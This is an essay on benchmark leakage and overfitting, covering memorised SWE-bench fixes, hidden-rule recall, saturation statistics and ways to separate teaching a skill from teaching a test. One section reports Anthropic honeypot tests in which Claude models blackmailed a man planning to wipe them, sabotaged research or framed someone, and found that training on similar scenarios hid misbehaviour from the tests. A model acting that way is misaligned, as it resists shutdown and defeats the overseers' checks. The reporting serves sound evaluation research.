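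Qin and colleagues wrote the start of Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. For the chorale task, its list included the permitted range of all four voices. The model listed at least one apparent hidden rule in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the models simply tried to solve the tasks, the figures were 9 of 63 for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3.

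Some of these could be good guesses, since the usual ranges of choral voices appear in textbooks. Another language model also classified which rules were hidden, and it may have made mistakes. An earlier report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, which Qin and colleagues were replicating, has stronger evidence. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the rule. A model only guessing sensible defaults should have followed the new instructions. This casts some doubt on Kimi's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's index.

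In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had memorized its solutions. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model the description of a problem in an open-source project and the old code, and the model's changes have to pass the project's tests. The projects had already fixed these problems, so the real fixes were public before the benchmark existed.

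OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some of the tasks. OpenAI gave examples but no count, so it's unclear how much this raised the models' scores.

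OpenAI also found that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it had left out.

The faulty tests make the leak more damaging. If those 82 tasks can't be passed without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can't score above 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Beyond that point, remembering the original fix may help more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

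OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, though it found some contamination there too. The cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### What helps once part of the pool has leaked?

Most defences only prevent further leaks. The ones that still help with questions that have already leaked depend to different degrees on knowing which questions those are:

| Response | Leaks it addresses | Does it help with questions that have already leaked? | Must the tester know which questions leaked? |
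|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring leaked questions | All | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing questions on a schedule | All | Yes, gradually | No |
| Comparing scores on old and new questions | All, if the new questions are still secret | It can reveal the leak | No |
| Marker strings | Copies on the web | Only if developers haven't trained on the copies yet | No |
| No-retention agreements | Questions sent to providers | No | No |
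| Submission limits, the Ladder and Thresholdout | Score reports | They slow further leaks | No |
| Data designed to resist training | Publication | No | No |

Suppose 200 questions in a pool of 1,000 have leaked. If the tester knows which ones, retiring them solves the problem. Otherwise, retiring 200 at random will remove about 40 leaked questions and leave 160 among the remaining 800, which is still a fifth. Adding 200 new questions then lowers the leaked share to about 16%, so the improvement comes entirely from the new questions. If the leak came from testing, retiring the most heavily used questions first should work better than retiring questions at random.

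A marker string is an unusual sequence of characters that a benchmark's author puts in every file so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training. It can also help detect a leak, because a model that reproduces the string has probably trained on a file containing it. But the string is lost when somebody rewords a question or copies a single one into a forum post, and it only keeps files out of training if developers choose to filter for it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering and putting benchmark files behind a password.

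Under a no-retention agreement, a provider promises to delete the questions that pass through its servers after the test, or at least not to train on them. The tester usually can't check whether the provider has kept this promise. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a more secure arrangement, in which a trusted third party runs the model on the questions, but they note that companies often won't share a proprietary model's weights.

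Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a Transformer, the design behind most language models, reads a question, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, which it uses while writing the answer. They suggest publishing these numbers instead of the text, since a model can continue from them but ordinary training requires the words.

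The numbers fit only the model that produced them, so testers would have to translate them for every other model, which could introduce errors. For one small model, the numbers for 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) take up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression. The method doesn't suit tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next, which rules out much of today's programming and office work. Researchers have recovered text from such numbers for some models. An attacker might not need their methods, because anyone who can get a model to answer the hidden question could also add an instruction to repeat it.

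Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can reveal a leak when nobody knows which questions got out. If a model that solves 60% of unseen questions has memorised a fifth of the old ones, it will score 8 points higher on the old questions. The tester would probably notice that gap with 500 questions in each group, where the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, but not with 100, where it is 6.9 points. As with altered questions, the two groups have to be equally hard.

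This comparison fails if training on leaked questions also helps with the rest of the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. For some benchmarks, the model's score rose by about 20% on both halves, and reworded copies raised scores as much as exact ones. Scores on related benchmarks typically did not improve, so what the model had learned was useful mainly for that one benchmark. Retiring the leaked half would not have removed the gain, and comparing the two halves would not have revealed the leak.

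## What kinds of overfitting does a pool leave untouched?

New questions can expose a model that has memorised old ones, but not one that has been trained on the same kind of question, because that training raises its score on all such questions, including those nobody has written yet. Castillo acknowledges this limit in the experiment with 48 drawings.

Overfitting to an item is *a* − *b*, the gap between a model's expected scores on a famous question and on unfamiliar questions of the same kind. Measuring overfitting to the kind takes a third number, *c*, the model's expected score on different tasks that use the same skill. If those tasks are equally hard, then

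overfitting to the kind = *b* − *c*

A pool supplies more questions for measuring *b*. Enlarging the pool, hiding it or replacing its contents makes *b* more precise or harder to inflate by memorising, but *c* stays unmeasured. Suppose a model could draw 60% of all subjects acceptably before its developer gave it extra training. Depending on what the developer trained it on, its scores might now be:

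| Extra training | Pelican on a bicycle | Other animals on vehicles | Maps, charts and floor plans | Comparison that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | No fault |
| The pelican | 90% | 60% | 60% | Pelican against other animals |
| Animals on vehicles | 90% | 90% | 60% | Animals on vehicles against maps and charts |
| Drawing in code generally | 90% | 90% | 90% | No fault, since the skill has improved |

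To catch the model that practised animals on vehicles, a tester has to ask for something like a floor plan.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word *benchmaxxing* for optimising a model towards a benchmark without training on its test questions, for instance by generating similar examples. The paper suggests looking for high scores that don't carry over to altered or newly written variants of the questions as evidence of benchmaxxing. This check works when the practice examples were narrow, but a model whose practice examples were varied enough to cover the variants would pass.

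### Practising half of a test

The experiments in which Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark show how much a pool can miss. The half that the model had not practised served as a supply of new questions. These are the gains, in percentage points, when the practice half consisted of exact copies:

| Benchmark | Gain on the practised half | Gain on the other half | Gap a tester would see |
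|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | about 20 | about 20 | about 0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 17 | 9 | 8 |

Even on ZebraLogic and MBPP, the gap is less than half of the gain on the practised questions.

Even a small share of equivalent questions in the training data can produce this effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples were equivalent to a benchmark question. When they mixed reworded MuSR questions into training data at that rate, scores on held-out MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. Training on texts about similar subjects without an equivalent problem barely changed the MuSR score, so the model was learning something about the problems themselves.

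We can judge whether the model learned a useful skill by comparing its scores on other benchmarks, which mostly did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, but acknowledge that their comparison tests were imperfect. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. Scores on a test that hard could stay flat even if the model had become somewhat better at reasoning about stories. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, which practice at logic puzzles is unlikely to help with much. HumanEval, their comparison for MBPP, is a much better match because both test the ability to write short programs.

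The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that a model can now overfit to a private test set it has never seen, if the private puzzles are too much like the public ones and the model has trained on enough public material. The foundation believes this is happening with its own benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it can't tell whether developers intend it.

Its evidence includes a line from Gemini 3's reasoning, "Target is Green (3)". ARC puzzles are grids of numbers that people usually see as colours, and 3 is green. If nothing in the test explained this code, the model must have learned it in training. That shows familiarity with this kind of puzzle, but not how many points it added to the model's score.

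### Sixty benchmarks and how they age

If developers gradually learn each kind of question, even a benchmark with hidden questions should stop separating the best models from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the benchmark allows.

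To measure saturation, they took the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ on each benchmark and divided the gap between them by its standard error:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

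That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated standard errors. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a benchmark with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so the 500 problems counted as about 22. With the full 500, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Using the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks barely changed their ranking by saturation (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

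*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private questions, and concluded that hiding the questions does not appear to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Another version of the paper counts eight private benchmarks among the same 60 and draws the same conclusion, so the classification is somewhat uncertain, and either count is too small to show that hiding questions doesn't prevent saturation.

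Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 benchmarks whose questions follow fixed templates with 46 whose questions don't, and found no significant difference in saturation (p = 0.10). They take this as a sign that avoiding templates does not by itself make a benchmark last longer, but with only 14 templated benchmarks, they could have missed a fairly large difference.

Age and size had the most consistent associations with saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. If the same five MATH-500 scores had come from 5,000 problems instead of 500, the index would have been 0.76 instead of 0.92.

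Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for a fixed kind of test until the leading scores converge, but they say their data can't identify the cause. Older tests may saturate simply because models have become good at what the tests measure, which would be a sign of progress.

Saturation is therefore a poor measure of overfitting, and it can fall while overfitting rises. Suppose five models all score 80% on 1,000 questions, so the saturation index is 1. If one developer trains for this kind of question and raises its model's score to 95%, the index falls to 0.03 and the benchmark appears more informative. If the other four developers then do the same, the index returns to 1.

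Changing the questions over time doesn't prevent saturation either. LiveBench, which replaces its questions on a schedule, had a saturation index of 0.99 because its top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. Those models had not mastered the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that better models could spread the scores out again.

### Training a model not to blackmail

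Tests of behaviour also use pools, and overfitting to the kind of question can have worse consequences there than the misleading score it produces on a mathematics test. A developer who overfits to a test for dangerous behaviour may no longer be able to detect that behaviour.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which this happened. Some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional scenarios called honeypots, which give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, a man is about to have the model wiped, and the emails it is handling reveal that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

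The researchers first tried training on the same kind of situation. They had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots similar in structure to the tests, collected responses, and kept those in which the model resisted temptation. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests:

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
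|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, ordinary good responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, responses that discuss the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

To get responses that discussed the ethics, they gave the model extra instructions while it was answering, such as being open about its uncertainty and respecting established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without being told to.

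Training on similar honeypots almost eliminated misbehaviour on these tests. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which looks for a wider range of bad behaviour, and the training did not reduce misbehaviour there. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

A larger pool of honeypots could have shown that the model had not merely learned to recognise a few stories, and it would have let the researchers measure the improvement precisely. With 10,000 new scenarios, a misbehaviour rate of 1% would have a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points. But if those scenarios had the same structure as the training examples, the rate would have stayed near 1% however many the researchers used, and they would have learned nothing about how the model behaved in the situations in the audit.

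The advice data did better. In those examples, a user faces the dilemma and asks the model what to do, so the model itself never has to choose whether to misbehave. Training on this data reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as training on 28 times as much text about honeypots, and the resulting model had the best overall score in the audit.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the choice of situation. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training works better when it looks less like the test.

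A released model fits the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Teaching the skill or teaching the test

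Training for a kind of question can be a good way to teach a skill. A company that wants its model to write better programs will naturally give it programming exercises, some of which will resemble a benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish such training from training on leaked questions and say it is not malpractice. They object that developers do it to different degrees, which distorts comparisons between models. Similarly, Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same score can justify different conclusions about two systems if their developers optimised them differently.

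Calling it teaching is most justified when the practice is broad. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers selected training text to suit particular benchmarks. Text chosen for one benchmark gave the best or joint-best result on that benchmark, but its effect on others was mixed. Selecting for ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, also helped on other knowledge tests. Selecting for WinoGrande helped on another language test, LAMBADA, but hurt results on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

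The researchers then selected text for a varied set of other benchmarks and tested the models on ten that they had not targeted. After an initial plateau, adding more varied targets kept improving the results on those ten. This is good evidence that practice for many kinds of question can produce wider ability. But the ten were also established benchmarks, so part of the improvement could come from learning how benchmark questions usually work.

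Narrow practice can fail to improve the broader ability. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that small models trained on questions about what people believe became very good at the benchmark they trained on, but their accuracy on other tests of the same ability stayed flat throughout training.

The study also found that before training, the models did worse on questions about what Anna thinks Ben believes than on questions about what Ben believes, as expected. After training they no longer did, which suggests that they had learned to match types of question to answers. Similar scores on both types are weak evidence of this when a model gets nearly everything right, because a model that had mastered the skill would also do well on both. They are more convincing alongside the lack of improvement on other tests.

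At the level of whole benchmarks, there is little sign that the ones developers optimise for exaggerate ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that laboratories had optimised for and once from benchmarks they had not. To keep the two estimates on one scale, the researchers included a shared benchmark in both sets, and they repeated the calculation with 20 different shared benchmarks. The differences between the two estimates were not much larger than those from splitting the benchmarks at random.

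This is evidence against a large boost that only some models got. It is much weaker evidence against a boost that all developers gave their models equally, because a statistical model such as Castillo's regression can account for an equal boost by estimating that the boosted benchmarks are easier. The test also depends on knowing which benchmarks the laboratories had optimised for.

### What would separate the two

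If a developer taught a model the skill, the model should also improve at other tasks that use it. Testing this requires agreement on what the skill is. If a benchmark is meant to measure only drawings of animals on vehicles, a model that has practised them thoroughly has learned the intended skill. If the benchmark is meant to measure drawing in code, then floor plans and maps are fair tests, and the tester should say so before seeing any results. Otherwise, either side can choose the tasks that suit its argument.

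The other tasks will rarely be exactly as hard as the benchmark, so it is better to compare improvements than scores. Suppose a company's old model solves 40% of the benchmark and 25% of the other tasks, while its new model solves 70% and 30%. The raw gains of 30 and 5 points are hard to compare because the scores started at different levels. In the Rasch model, going from 40% to 70% is an increase in ability of 1.25 units. The same increase would raise the score on the other tasks from 25% to 54%. The new model reached only 30%, so most of its gain on the benchmark did not carry over.

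If it had reached 54%, the developer would have a good case for having taught the skill, even after deliberately training for the benchmark. The case would be stronger if the tester had chosen the other tasks after training ended, since the developer could otherwise have trained for those too.

Comparing two companies' models is harder, because the tester may have no earlier version of each that lacked the practice. The tester can instead give both models the same practice before the test. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 55%, but after both train on the same set of exercises they score 72% and 71%. Most of A's original lead then came from preparation. This method requires permission to train the models, which is easy to get for open models and often impossible for closed ones. It also measures the models after practice, while a customer who uses model B today gets the unpractised version.

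Testing on only one other kind of task can repeat the original mistake of relying on a single item, even if the tester uses a thousand different floor plans. Suppose the model's improvement has a standard deviation of 8 points across kinds of task. The standard error of the average improvement is then 4 points with four kinds of task and 2 points with 16, however many questions the tester asks of each kind.
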